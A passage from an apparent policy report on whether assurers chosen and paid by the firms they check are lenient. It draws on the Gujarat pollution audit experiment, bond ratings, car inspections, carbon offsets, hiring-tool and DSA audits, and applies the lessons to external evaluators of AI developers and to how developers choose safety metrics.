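Defenders of the client-pays model point to four checks on leniency: reputation, a large number of clients, legal liability and professional discipline. These checks work mostly by raising p or L, and each depends on conditions that may not hold in a market with only a few AI developers.

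An assurer's concern for its reputation protects readers only if false reports eventually come to light and somebody then punishes the assurer. In financial auditing, a bankruptcy often exposes the error, and lenders and shareholders who have lost money want to know why. An AI developer's overstated safety score might never be exposed in this way. If a model has a dangerous ability that nobody misuses, readers can't tell an evaluator who missed it from one who was right. A false figure for training compute is even less likely to be exposed, because it may cause no visible harm.

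The assurer's other clients must also care about its reputation. A company that needs to convince sceptical lenders will leave an auditor they no longer trust, but a developer that wants a reassuring paragraph for its launch announcement might not mind, or could even prefer, an evaluator with a record of leniency. So reputation works best where readers such as insurers, large customers or regulators can reject reports from assurers they distrust.

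Reputation is worth more to an assurer with many clients. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argues that a bigger audit firm has more to lose if it is caught going easy on a client, because it puts its other clients' business at risk. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, likewise treats fee income from many sources as the key part of an auditor's private incentives. Suppose every client is worth $10 million in future profit, being honest about one client costs the assurer $4 million, and exposure would drive away all the others. An assurer with 50 clients would lose $490 million if exposed, so honesty makes financial sense once the chance of exposure is just above 0.8%. An evaluator with three developers as clients would lose $20 million, so the chance would have to be above 20%.

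A big accounting firm that checked AI developers could lose some of its thousands of other clients if it were caught going easy on one, which gives it an advantage over a specialist evaluator. This deterrent is weaker if those clients don't regard a mistake about an AI model as a sign of bad auditing. A partner who depends on one account is also in the same position however large the firm is, although *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found evidence that auditors reported more conservatively for their larger clients, as they would if concern for their reputation outweighed dependence on the client.

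Legal liability requires someone who can sue, a standard by which a court can tell careless work from bad luck, and an assurer with enough money to pay. Shareholders who relied on false accounts have a recognisable loss, but a person harmed by a chatbot would find it much harder to show that an evaluator's report caused the harm. A small evaluator with $5 million in assets also cannot lose $50 million. With L capped at $5 million, the chance of exposure would have to exceed 80% before honesty became the more profitable choice.

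The law can also shrink the penalty for firms that do have money. Moore and colleagues note that US legislation in 1995, which the accounting industry supported, moved securities fraud cases from joint and several liability towards proportionate liability. If its client was bankrupt, an auditor responsible for a fifth of a $100 million loss might have had to pay all of it under the older rule, but would pay $20 million under the newer one. In the running example, this change raises the chance of exposure needed to keep the assurer honest from 4% to 20%.

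Auditors can face professional discipline before a disaster occurs. An inspector can review the files of an audit that nobody has complained about and find that the auditor accepted a weak explanation. This requires written standards, access to the files, and the power to fine people or bar them from practice. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and sanction the auditors of listed companies. An accountant who gives assurance on a developer's figures still answers to a professional body, but an external evaluator generally has no licence to lose and no settled standards to be judged against.

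An assurer can also discipline its staff through internal review. Moore and colleagues favour this because it is quicker and closer to the work than a lawsuit, and because people reason more self-critically when they must explain themselves to a respected expert whose views they cannot guess. Arthur Andersen had such experts in its Professional Standards Group, but Andersen's senior leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron. An evaluation company with thirty staff may not have a separate review group, and its reviewers would probably know how much of their salaries came from the developer under review.

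## What do experiments and records show about assurers chosen by the firm?

The most direct test of the client-pays model took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state's environmental regulator let Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues change who chose and paid the auditors of more than two hundred polluting factories. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), they compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements of the same smoke and waste water, and found that auditors chosen and paid by the factories were lenient. Researchers have found signs of similar leniency in bond ratings, car inspections and carbon offsets, though with weaker methods. The evidence from financial audits is more mixed.

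### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme has required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to file an annual environmental audit. The plant hires a private audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, and reports to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The scheme's safeguards are much like those in accounting. The Board recertifies each audit team every two years and can strike off an auditor that files false reports. A team may audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm may serve the same plant for at most three years in a row.

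Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000–15,000 rupees (about $200–300). Plants that disclosed what they paid reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

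The sample consisted of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
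- Staff from independent engineering colleges went back to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew about the 20% chance, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

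Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of the plants audited under the old rules, without telling the auditors that this might happen. For each system, the researchers therefore had both an auditor's and a college's reading of the same pollutants at the same plants.

Under the old rules, about 44% of the re-measured readings were above the legal limit, but the auditors had reported only about 16% as above it. They had falsely reported about 29% of all readings as compliant (figures are rounded).

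Auditors' readings for dust in boiler smoke put 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, where a plant complies without looking suspiciously clean. Re-measurement put only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit, compared with 7% above it in the auditors' reports. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to obey the law, the re-measurements would also have clustered just under the limit. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported. Many auditors seem to have written down a safe number without measuring anything.

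| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-measured dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as compliant | 29% | about 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far too many dust readings just under the limit.

The same audit firm could report fairly honestly at one plant and leniently at another, depending on the rules it worked under. Duflo and colleagues compared firms that worked under both the old and new rules, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at its other plants. Because each firm was compared with itself, the gap does not simply reflect better auditors volunteering for the new system, which paid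 more.

Changing auditors' incentives helped a great deal in Gujarat, although the theory that most leniency is unconscious implies that it might not help much. However, an auditor who invents a reading presumably knows it, so the experiment does not show that incentives would work as well on an assurer who measures carefully and then interprets a doubtful result in the client's favour.

### Did the factories pollute less?

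About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Plants under the new rules had reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarged the estimate. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

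The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. This makes sense because a plant slightly above the limit had little reason to worry about an honest report. The Board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

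Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air, but they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They also say that two years may be too short to tell whether the reform would last, since the people doing the re-measuring might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Which of the four changes mattered?

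Every plant in the new system got all the reforms together, so the experiment cannot show the effect of random assignment alone. The sample was too small to test each reform separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some would work alone. If auditors got a pay rise without checks, they could keep the money and go on inventing readings. If the Board checked readings but plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. An auditor assigned at random but paid 24,000 rupees could not afford the laboratory tests.

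There is some evidence on the individual parts, but none of it comes from random assignment. Pollution readings in the reformed group fell during the first year, probably because plants were cleaning up. They then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy pay began, while readings under the old rules stayed flat. This suggests that accuracy pay made auditors more honest even after the other three changes.

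Re-measurement may also have improved accuracy on its own. Auditors who had recently had a reading re-measured at a plant under the old rules reported more accurately at such plants, even though the plants still chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues treat this result as tentative. If it is right, a regulator could get some of the benefit while still letting firms choose their auditors.

Laboratory experiments are better suited to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. They also let researchers observe violations of independence directly, which is nearly impossible in a real audit. *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?* (Mayhew and Pike, 2004) describes experimental markets in which either managers or investors could hire and fire the auditor. The proportion of violations was significantly lower when investors held this power. Fewer violations also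 appeared to increase participants' total gains in the market.

This supports the view that selection itself matters. How much it matters is less clear outside the laboratory, where an auditor might depend on one client for a whole career and investors may be too scattered to choose an auditor.

When an investor pays for a rating, the investor's position is also likely to bias it, according to the experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018). For example, an investor who already owns a bond would prefer a high rating. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably scrutinise the rating. Similarly, a business that has already built its products on a developer's model might not want an evaluator to find that the model is unsafe.

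### Bond ratings before and after the issuer paid

In 1970, the rating agency Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds. Standard and Poor's (S&P), the other main American agency, continued to charge investors until July 1974, when it also began charging issuers. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used S&P's change to test whether the source of payment affected the ratings.

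A study of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 used Moody's rating of each bond as a benchmark for S&P's. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. A general improvement in the economy could not easily explain the rise, because it should have raised Moody's ratings too.

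The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving a typical issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised ratings only where it had more reason to please the issuer, because the fees were likely to be higher or the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

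A higher rating can still be accurate, though. An issuer that pays an agency may also give it more private information, and S&P's earlier ratings could have been too low. Some later evidence points this way. More optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher profits, and after the switch those agencies became better at predicting defaults than investor-paid agencies. Nobody could go back and measure how risky a bond really was in 1974, so Jiang and colleagues could show that the ratings rose but could not show directly that they became less accurate.

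Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. That pattern is harder to explain by one agency having better information.

### Car inspections and competition

In New York State, car owners choose which licensed garage will test their car's emissions. The state fixes the price, so a garage cannot attract customers by charging less, but it can attract them by passing cars that should fail. The test brings in little money ($27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere at the time of the study). The larger incentive is the owner's repair business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

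*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 28 million car tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 facilities. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A car's chance of passing rose by roughly 0.07 percentage points for each additional rival within 0.2 miles. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more nearby rival meant that about one in 100 cars that should have failed got through.

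The estimate covers only the additional leniency that comes with another rival. It excludes any leniency a garage would show without nearby competitors, since that garage also wants its customers back. Earlier research estimated that 20% to 50% of failing cars passed fraudulently on an older tailpipe test, which mechanics could manipulate more easily.

The garages' locations were not random, so cars in areas with many garages might be in better condition. Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's mileage, age, make and model, along with the neighbourhood and year of the test, and pass rates still rose with the number of garages nearby. They also examined 442 facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities. These facilities have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise in this way.

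A difference in the test rules provides further evidence of cheating. A mechanic can clear a car's stored fault codes before a test, but this also resets several indicators that take time to become ready again. Cars built before model year 2001 could be tested with two indicators unready, while newer cars were allowed only one, which made cheating this way harder. Each additional competing garage raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones, so garages under the same competitive pressure were apparently lenient mainly where the test made it easy.

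The evidence from garages gives some support to the economic theory that a second rating agency can make ratings worse. New garages responded to competition even more strongly than established ones, as one might expect, since they badly needed customers. Competition among AI evaluators could therefore lower costs and attract talent, but it could also help developers find an evaluator likely to assess them favorably.

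### Supply chains and carbon offsets

Companies that buy from overseas factories often rely on outside auditors to check for unsafe or illegal working conditions. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring global supply chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 such audits. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had personally inspected before, and less experienced or less trained teams also reported fewer. The first finding fits the familiarity threat described in the accountants' code. The second is a reason not to blame every weak report on money, since an auditor may not know what to look for.

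Carbon offsets are a more disputed case. A project developer might protect a forest and sell credits to companies that want to compensate for their own emissions. According to Drilled, a climate news outlet, the developer hires an auditor from a list approved by a registry. If the auditor accepts the project's claims, the registry can issue the credits.

Coglianese and Giles, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, examined 95 projects whose benefits earlier research had found to be significantly overstated. The projects were listed on Verra, the largest voluntary carbon registry. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025), 64% of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024 had worked on these projects. In *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (*Science*, 2025), Giles and Coglianese write that more than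 80% of issued credits might not reflect real reductions in emissions.

The 64% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Coglianese and Giles started with projects already known to be bad, so they could not compare how often auditors approve good and bad ones. The 95 projects were just under 4% of Verra's 2,485 registered projects. An auditor that checked 25 randomly chosen projects would have about a 62% chance of having checked at least one of the 95, however careful it was.

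Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* also objects to how the projects were selected. It adds that four auditors were responsible for most of the problematic validations, that Verra suspended four auditors over 37 rice projects, and that some of the other cases involve alleged fraud by the developers. Verra is defending its own system, but its point that a developer can deceive an honest auditor is fair. However, the 95 projects are only those that somebody had examined and found faulty, and the number of bad projects among the rest could be much higher.

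The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can measure the central claims. A credit is worth something only if the project is additional, meaning that the reduction would not have happened without money from credits, and the carbon stays out of the atmosphere permanently. Coglianese and Giles, quoted in Accounting Today's *Auditors fail in role of safeguarding carbon offsets*, say that "no quantitative measurement" can demonstrate either condition. Auditors must instead judge whether the developer's assumptions are credible.

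Giles thinks this makes the client's influence harder to resist. In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects study finds* (2025), she argues that auditors might interpret evidence in favour of the developers who pay them without consciously deciding to. An auditor who approves an optimistic deforestation forecast for an offset can sincerely believe it, whereas inventing a dust reading in Gujarat requires writing down a false number.

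Verra replies that auditors only have to decide whether a project followed the rules, which already allow for uncertainty through deductions and reserves. That is a reasonable description of an auditor's job, but if the rules permit an exaggerated baseline, an auditor can do the work correctly and still approve an exaggerated credit. Verra also asks who would pay for audits if the developers did not, and argues that prices have to be negotiated because every project is different. That variation would make a flat fee like the one in Gujarat harder to set.

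### Why financial audits give a less clear answer

Researchers who study financial audits can rarely find out what a company's profits should have been, so they look at audit decisions that clients dislike. One example is a going-concern opinion, in which the auditor warns that the company may not survive the coming year. If fees for consulting and other non-audit work make auditors lenient, auditors who earn more from such work should give fewer of these warnings to struggling clients.

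DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied financially distressed American companies and found no significant link between non-audit fees and auditors' warnings that a company might fail. They suggested that auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than to gain by pleasing a client.

This is evidence against the idea that auditors' opinions become more lenient as clients pay them more. It does not test the client-pays model, though, because every company in the sample hired and paid its own auditor. The study compared auditors with larger and smaller non-audit fees, so it could not have detected leniency common to all of them.

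The difference from Gujarat may also come from the penalties. An American auditor who missed an approaching bankruptcy could face investor lawsuits within a year or two. In Gujarat, auditors could in theory lose their certification, but the Board considered the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. If expected penalties keep auditors honest, that would explain both results.

Falaschetti, Brown and Orlando, in *Auditor Independence and Earnings Quality*, also note that scholarly research had not supported the popular belief in a link between auditor independence and the quality of reported earnings. They allow that dependence on consulting fees may improve the reported figures. An auditor who has advised a client on its computer systems, for instance, might know better where mistakes are likely to occur.

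Companies may also influence their auditor's opinion by changing auditors. A simple comparison of reports before and after a change can miss this, because companies in trouble are more likely both to switch and to get a bad report from their next auditor. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, therefore estimated what report each British company in his sample would have received if it had made the opposite decision about whether to switch. He concluded that companies would have received unfavourable reports more often under those opposite decisions, which suggests that opinion shopping worked. His result depends on how well a statistical model can predict these hypothetical reports.

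Regulators often respond to such worries by making companies disclose what they pay their auditors, but this can backfire. *Independence in Appearance and in Fact* (2004) describes laboratory markets that became less efficient when non-audit fees were disclosed, if the fees misled investors about the auditor's independence. A list of payments from AI developers to evaluators could also mislead readers, by making a harmless contract look corrupt or an evaluator that works for free look independent.

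Sustainability assurance will eventually provide another test, but most of the first mandatory reports under ISSA 5000 will probably not appear until 2028.

### From factories to AI developers

The Gujarat experiment shows developers and regulators that an assurer's good record under one arrangement is weak evidence of how it will behave under another. Certification, limits on repeat work and the threat of expulsion were in place before the experiment, and they did not stop auditors from making up readings. AI evaluators may well be more scrupulous than these auditors were, but nobody would have known how bad the Gujarat reports were without a second set of measurements.

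Those measurements were easy to check because an engineer could return to the same chimney ten days later, use the same standard method and compare the result with the auditor's. A score on an AI test comes closest to this, because a second team could repeat the test if the developer gave it the same version of the model with the same settings. Nobody will repeat a training run that took months just to check how much compute it used, so an outsider has to rely on records and hardware data from the original run, most of which the developer controls.

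Re-measurement also can't check readings that no one took. Around 30% of the plants in Gujarat filed no audit report in a given year, under both the old and new rules. Under the old rules, the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely not to file. A developer's incident log has the same weakness, since no one can recheck an incident that was never recorded.

A claim that a model's safeguards are adequate is more like a claim about carbon offsets than a dust reading, because two honest evaluators could run the same tests and disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Repeating the tests would therefore not necessarily expose a lenient evaluator. Someone would have to review the reasoning, and an accuracy bonus would be hard to calculate without an agreed right answer.

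Random checks also work better when there are many small measurements. If a college re-measures each reading with a 20% chance, an auditor who invents ten readings has about an 89% chance of having at least one re-measured. At the same rate, an evaluator that produces one major report a year would wait five years, on average, for its first check. A regulator could recheck every report, since there are only a few leading developers, but each recheck might take weeks of expert work.

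The law in Gujarat already specified which pollutants to measure and the limit for each, so plants that could choose a lenient auditor still could not exclude a pollutant such as dust. AI developers often choose the test, the passing score and the definition of an incident, and randomly assigning an evaluator would leave all of those choices with them.

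## What can go wrong when the firm chooses the metrics?

An assurance conclusion covers only whether a figure follows its criteria, so an accurate figure can still mislead if the criteria leave out what readers most need to know. Accountants try to prevent this by requiring the assurer to check the criteria before accepting the work and again while planning it.

### When are criteria suitable?

According to the IAASB, suitable criteria have five characteristics. The examples here are imaginary.

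- Relevance: the resulting information helps users make decisions. The number of safety tests a developer ran would not help a hospital decide whether to use its model.
- Completeness: the information omits nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions. A test of a model's safeguards might fail this if it ignored people who try to trick the model.
- Reliability: different assurers would get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. They would not if a developer counted "serious" incidents without saying what makes one serious.
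- Neutrality: the information is free from bias. A rule that treats every ambiguous answer as a safe one would favour the developer.
- Understandability: the users can understand the information.

An assurer can presume that criteria set by law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. The same applies to criteria from a recognised expert body with a transparent process, if they are relevant to the users. The assurer cannot presume that criteria the firm wrote for the engagement are suitable, and they are unsuitable if the figure or the assurance report would mislead users. The assurer therefore has to consider how users will interpret the figure, as well as whether the firm followed its own criteria.

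The IAASB also thinks the users or the engaging party should ideally acknowledge that such criteria suit the users' purposes. This is a weak safeguard when a developer hires its own assurer, because the developer is then the engaging party and can vouch for criteria it wrote.

An assurer that discovers unsuitable criteria after accepting the work must discuss them with the client and consider withdrawing. If it stays, it must give a qualified conclusion (clean except for a stated problem), an adverse one, or none at all. These duties should stop crude deception, but they are less useful against criteria that are merely convenient for the client, because the assurer decides what counts as misleading and could lose the client by objecting.

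### Four choices that can change a figure

A firm that writes its own criteria can influence its figures in four ways. It defines what it counts, such as which events are incidents. It chooses which products or activities a figure covers, so a total for training compute might exclude abandoned runs. It picks the reporting period. It also decides which figures to submit for assurance, and can leave the others unchecked or unpublished.

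Suppose a developer tests whether its model refuses harmful requests. The model refuses 990 of 1,000 ordinary ones, which ask plainly for something dangerous. It refuses only 120 of 200 adversarial ones, which use tricks such as presenting the request as part of a novel. The developer could accurately report any of these figures:

| Refusal rate | What the developer counts |
|---|---|
| 99% | Ordinary requests (990 of 1,000) |
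| 92.5% | All requests in the test (1,110 of 1,200) |
| 79.5% | The average of the two rates, with equal weight |
| 60% | Adversarial requests (120 of 200) |

An assurer could give a clean conclusion on any of them, provided the developer explains the count clearly and the assurer considers it suitable for the intended readers. The 92.5% depends on the mix of requests, so it is not necessarily a fair compromise. If the developer had used 5,000 ordinary requests and the model had refused them at the same rate, the combined figure would be 97.5% for the same model.

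The definition of a refusal matters too. Suppose that 30 of the 80 adversarial requests that got through received incomplete answers. If the developer counts those as refusals, the adversarial refusal rate rises from 60% to 75%. The developer could also measure how many attackers the model withstands instead of how many requests it refuses. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the model would withstand all five attempts by an attacker only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵).

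The developer can report only a flattering period. For example, it can improve its safety filter in June and report only tests from July, even though customers used the weaker version all spring. It can also submit the 99% figure for assurance and not publish the adversarial results.

The right figure depends on the reader. A company that wants a chatbot for its own staff will mostly see ordinary requests, so the 99% may be useful. An official worried about determined attackers needs the 60%, and perhaps the 8% as well, because the 99% leaves out 80 of the 90 requests that got through.

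If the developer advertised that its model "refuses 99% of harmful requests" and mentioned the exclusion only in an appendix, an assurer would have good grounds to reject the criteria as incomplete. The assurer would find it harder to object to "99% on our standard request test", even though many readers would remember only the number. ISAE 3000 suggests that an assurer whose work covers one part of a broader subject consider whether the firm has less favourable results that it isn't reporting. But it says only that this "may be appropriate", so the assurer has little basis for insisting.

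### New York City's hiring law

The law can take some of these choices away from the firm. Since July 2023, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* has required employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to have them independently audited for race and sex bias every year, publish the results, and notify candidates. Employers still hire the auditors themselves, as *Auditing Work* (2024) explains.

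The city's rules fix the metric, which is called the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer can't replace the ratio with a more flattering measure, but according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law doesn't stop it from excluding particular periods of historical data as long as it discloses this.

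The employer has much more control over whether the law applies. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, reports that the law was first drafted to cover most automated hiring tools but that its scope changed late in the drafting. The final version covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. An employer whose recruiters treat a tool's score as one factor among several can decide that the tool falls outside the law, and candidates cannot easily check how much weight the score had.

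In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, but they may also not have used automated tools, or may have concluded that theirs were exempt. Because employers have so much discretion, Wright and colleagues could not treat a missing report as proof of a violation, a situation they call "null compliance".

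Nearly all the audits that were found had impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided that the law didn't cover them. The second possibility is similar to ratings shopping.

The city has not done much to find out which employers are really exempt. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city agency's enforcement of the law "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Across 32 companies, the Comptroller's team found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of the companies may have had a good explanation.

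A fixed metric also has problems. Gerchick and colleagues (2025), who collected 44 of the law's public audit reports, note that even some auditors who have done this work do not consider the audits a holistic evaluation of a hiring tool. For example, a tool that picked candidates at random would tend to have excellent impact ratios but would be useless for finding good employees.

### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

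Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an annual independent audit of their compliance with duties such as protecting children and assessing risks to society. However, the DSA leaves these companies considerable power over the audit criteria.

Each platform selects its own auditor and checks that the auditor is independent. But *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the platform to give the auditor access to its data, systems and staff, and bars it from influencing the auditor's methods or conclusions. The auditor must reach reasonable assurance and attach its contract with the platform to the report.

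Under the same rules, auditors are to base their criteria on the benchmarks the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. If a platform meets its benchmark but the auditor has remarks about that benchmark, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". For instance, if a platform defined a prompt response to complaints as one within 30 days, an auditor who thought 30 days too slow could still give a positive conclusion with a comment. This is more lenient than ISAE 3000, under which an assurer that finds the criteria unsuitable cannot give a clean conclusion.

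The accounting firm Deloitte, which audits platforms under the DSA, says in its *Internet Regulation Updater* that the final rules removed any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria. Many audit providers and platforms had asked for audits to be based on the platforms' benchmarks. Deloitte adds that a platform's managers and "their chosen auditor" can discuss what kind of remark the auditor would make and when. Discussing possible criticisms with the client may make it harder for the auditor to make them.

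In a statement in the audit report on its app store, Google (2025) accepts responsibility for "making legal interpretations and developing operational benchmarks". Somebody has to do this, because the DSA contains many phrases that an auditor cannot test directly. For example, it bans platforms from showing a user advertisements based on profiling when they know "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor.

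*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how the first audits of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok dealt with phrases such as "reasonable certainty" about a user's age. For Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, this meant the age that the user had stated, so a twelve-year-old who claimed to be 25 would count as an adult. YouTube's auditors wrote that its system sorted minors from adults using various sources of data, but gave no accuracy figures. EY audited both companies and reached positive conclusions under two quite different interpretations of the same phrase.

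Meta's interpretation has some legal support, since the DSA does not oblige platforms to collect extra personal data to identify minors. Meta also stopped showing any advertisements to users it identified as minors, which goes further than the law requires. But a parent who read the positive conclusion might assume that somebody had checked how well the platform recognises children.

Solarova and colleagues also found that auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence tended to reach worse conclusions. KPMG, which audited TikTok, acknowledged that it couldn't establish whether users' settings had properly changed their recommendations throughout the period, and it reached a negative conclusion. YouTube's auditors reached a positive conclusion using claims that no published statistics supported. This comparison covers only four reports, and the confidential versions may contain more evidence.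 *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined audits of nineteen platforms and search engines and also found significant problems in how auditors verified the companies' transparency practices.

The problem is worse for duties with no natural benchmark, such as assessing risks to public health or political debate. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025) reviews the nineteen first-round reports and finds that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing these risks. It concludes that platforms largely define the standards for judging their own risk management.

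FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter), was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on these duties. In one case X claimed to have separately assessed the risks from its use of data but failed to produce the assessment. X did not follow FTI's recommendations on these duties. Its reasons included an ongoing Commission investigation and the risk that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round X hired a different auditor, BDO, which gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was investigating.

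Companies can have good reasons to change auditors, and some other EU rules require it. But BDO belongs to an industry group that had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in such cases, so X could expect BDO to be less critical than FTI. AliExpress was the only other company of the nineteen to change its auditor between the two rounds.

These withheld conclusions make the overall results harder to interpret. KPMG (2026) reports that positive opinions rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. It describes this as steady improvement, but KPMG audits platforms and so has an interest in the system looking successful. Opinions that were positive with comments make up the rest in each round, so the percentages appear to exclude duties on which auditors gave no opinion. If so, a platform could help lower the share of negative opinions without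 improving anything, by replacing a critical auditor with one that gives no opinion.

### What SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover

AI developers often cite SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates to reassure business customers. Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. For both the reports and the certificates, an outside auditor checks the firm against published criteria, but the firm largely decides what the audit covers.

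A SOC 2 report comes from a true assurance engagement, in which an accountant gives reasonable assurance on a company's controls over its systems and its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Reports normally cover security, and the company decides whether to add any of the other four.

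The client also writes the description of the system that the accountant examines. A developer could describe only its paid service for businesses and leave out its free chatbot and the computers on which it trains new models. It can exclude the controls of suppliers, such as its cloud provider, if the report discloses this. The client also chooses the period the report covers. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over several months.

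A clean SOC 2 report may be good evidence that a developer restricts which employees can read customers' conversations. A customer can't use it to judge whether the model refuses dangerous requests, because the SOC 2 criteria cover the company's controls over systems and data.

A developer seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification decides which of its activities the management system covers, and the certificate states that scope. It also sets its own objectives for AI and writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it has adopted from the standard and justifies leaving out any others. The certifier reviews these decisions, so the developer can't exclude controls without giving a reason. But one developer might certify a single product and another its whole company, and both could display the same certification on their websites, so a customer would have to read the scope to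 tell them apart.

### The case for letting the firm write its metrics

Many of the figures that AI developers publish have no settled standard, so waiting for one could mean having no figures at all. Anthropic, for instance, uses its own capability index. An official test could also go out of date quickly, as people find new ways to trick models and developers train their models to pass it. A law can require a metric that is easy to audit but covers only a small part of the problem, as with the impact ratio.

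CCIA Europe (2023), a technology industry association, made a similar argument about the DSA, asking for flexible audit rules based on existing practice. Its members prefer looser rules, but Solarova and colleagues, who criticise the DSA audits, also warn that too much standardisation could produce rigid rules that don't fit different platforms or new algorithms.

These are good reasons for a firm to propose metrics, but not for it to have the final say. If five developers each design their own refusal test, customers can't tell which model is safest, however carefully an assurer checks each result. A regulator or group of users could ask for changes to a developer's proposal without having to design a test from scratch.

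The best argument for letting a firm choose the metrics is probably that it knows its own systems. A developer's engineers may be the only people who know that harmful requests get through far more often in Welsh than in English. They could use that knowledge to design a harder test, or to hide the weakness by testing only in English.

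## Who chooses, pays and restricts the outsiders who check AI developers?

Developers of the most advanced AI models usually choose their own external evaluators, much as companies choose their auditors. Unlike auditors, some of the best-known evaluators refuse payment from the firms they check. Developers still control access to their models and records, and they often have the right to remove passages from a report or to approve it before publication.

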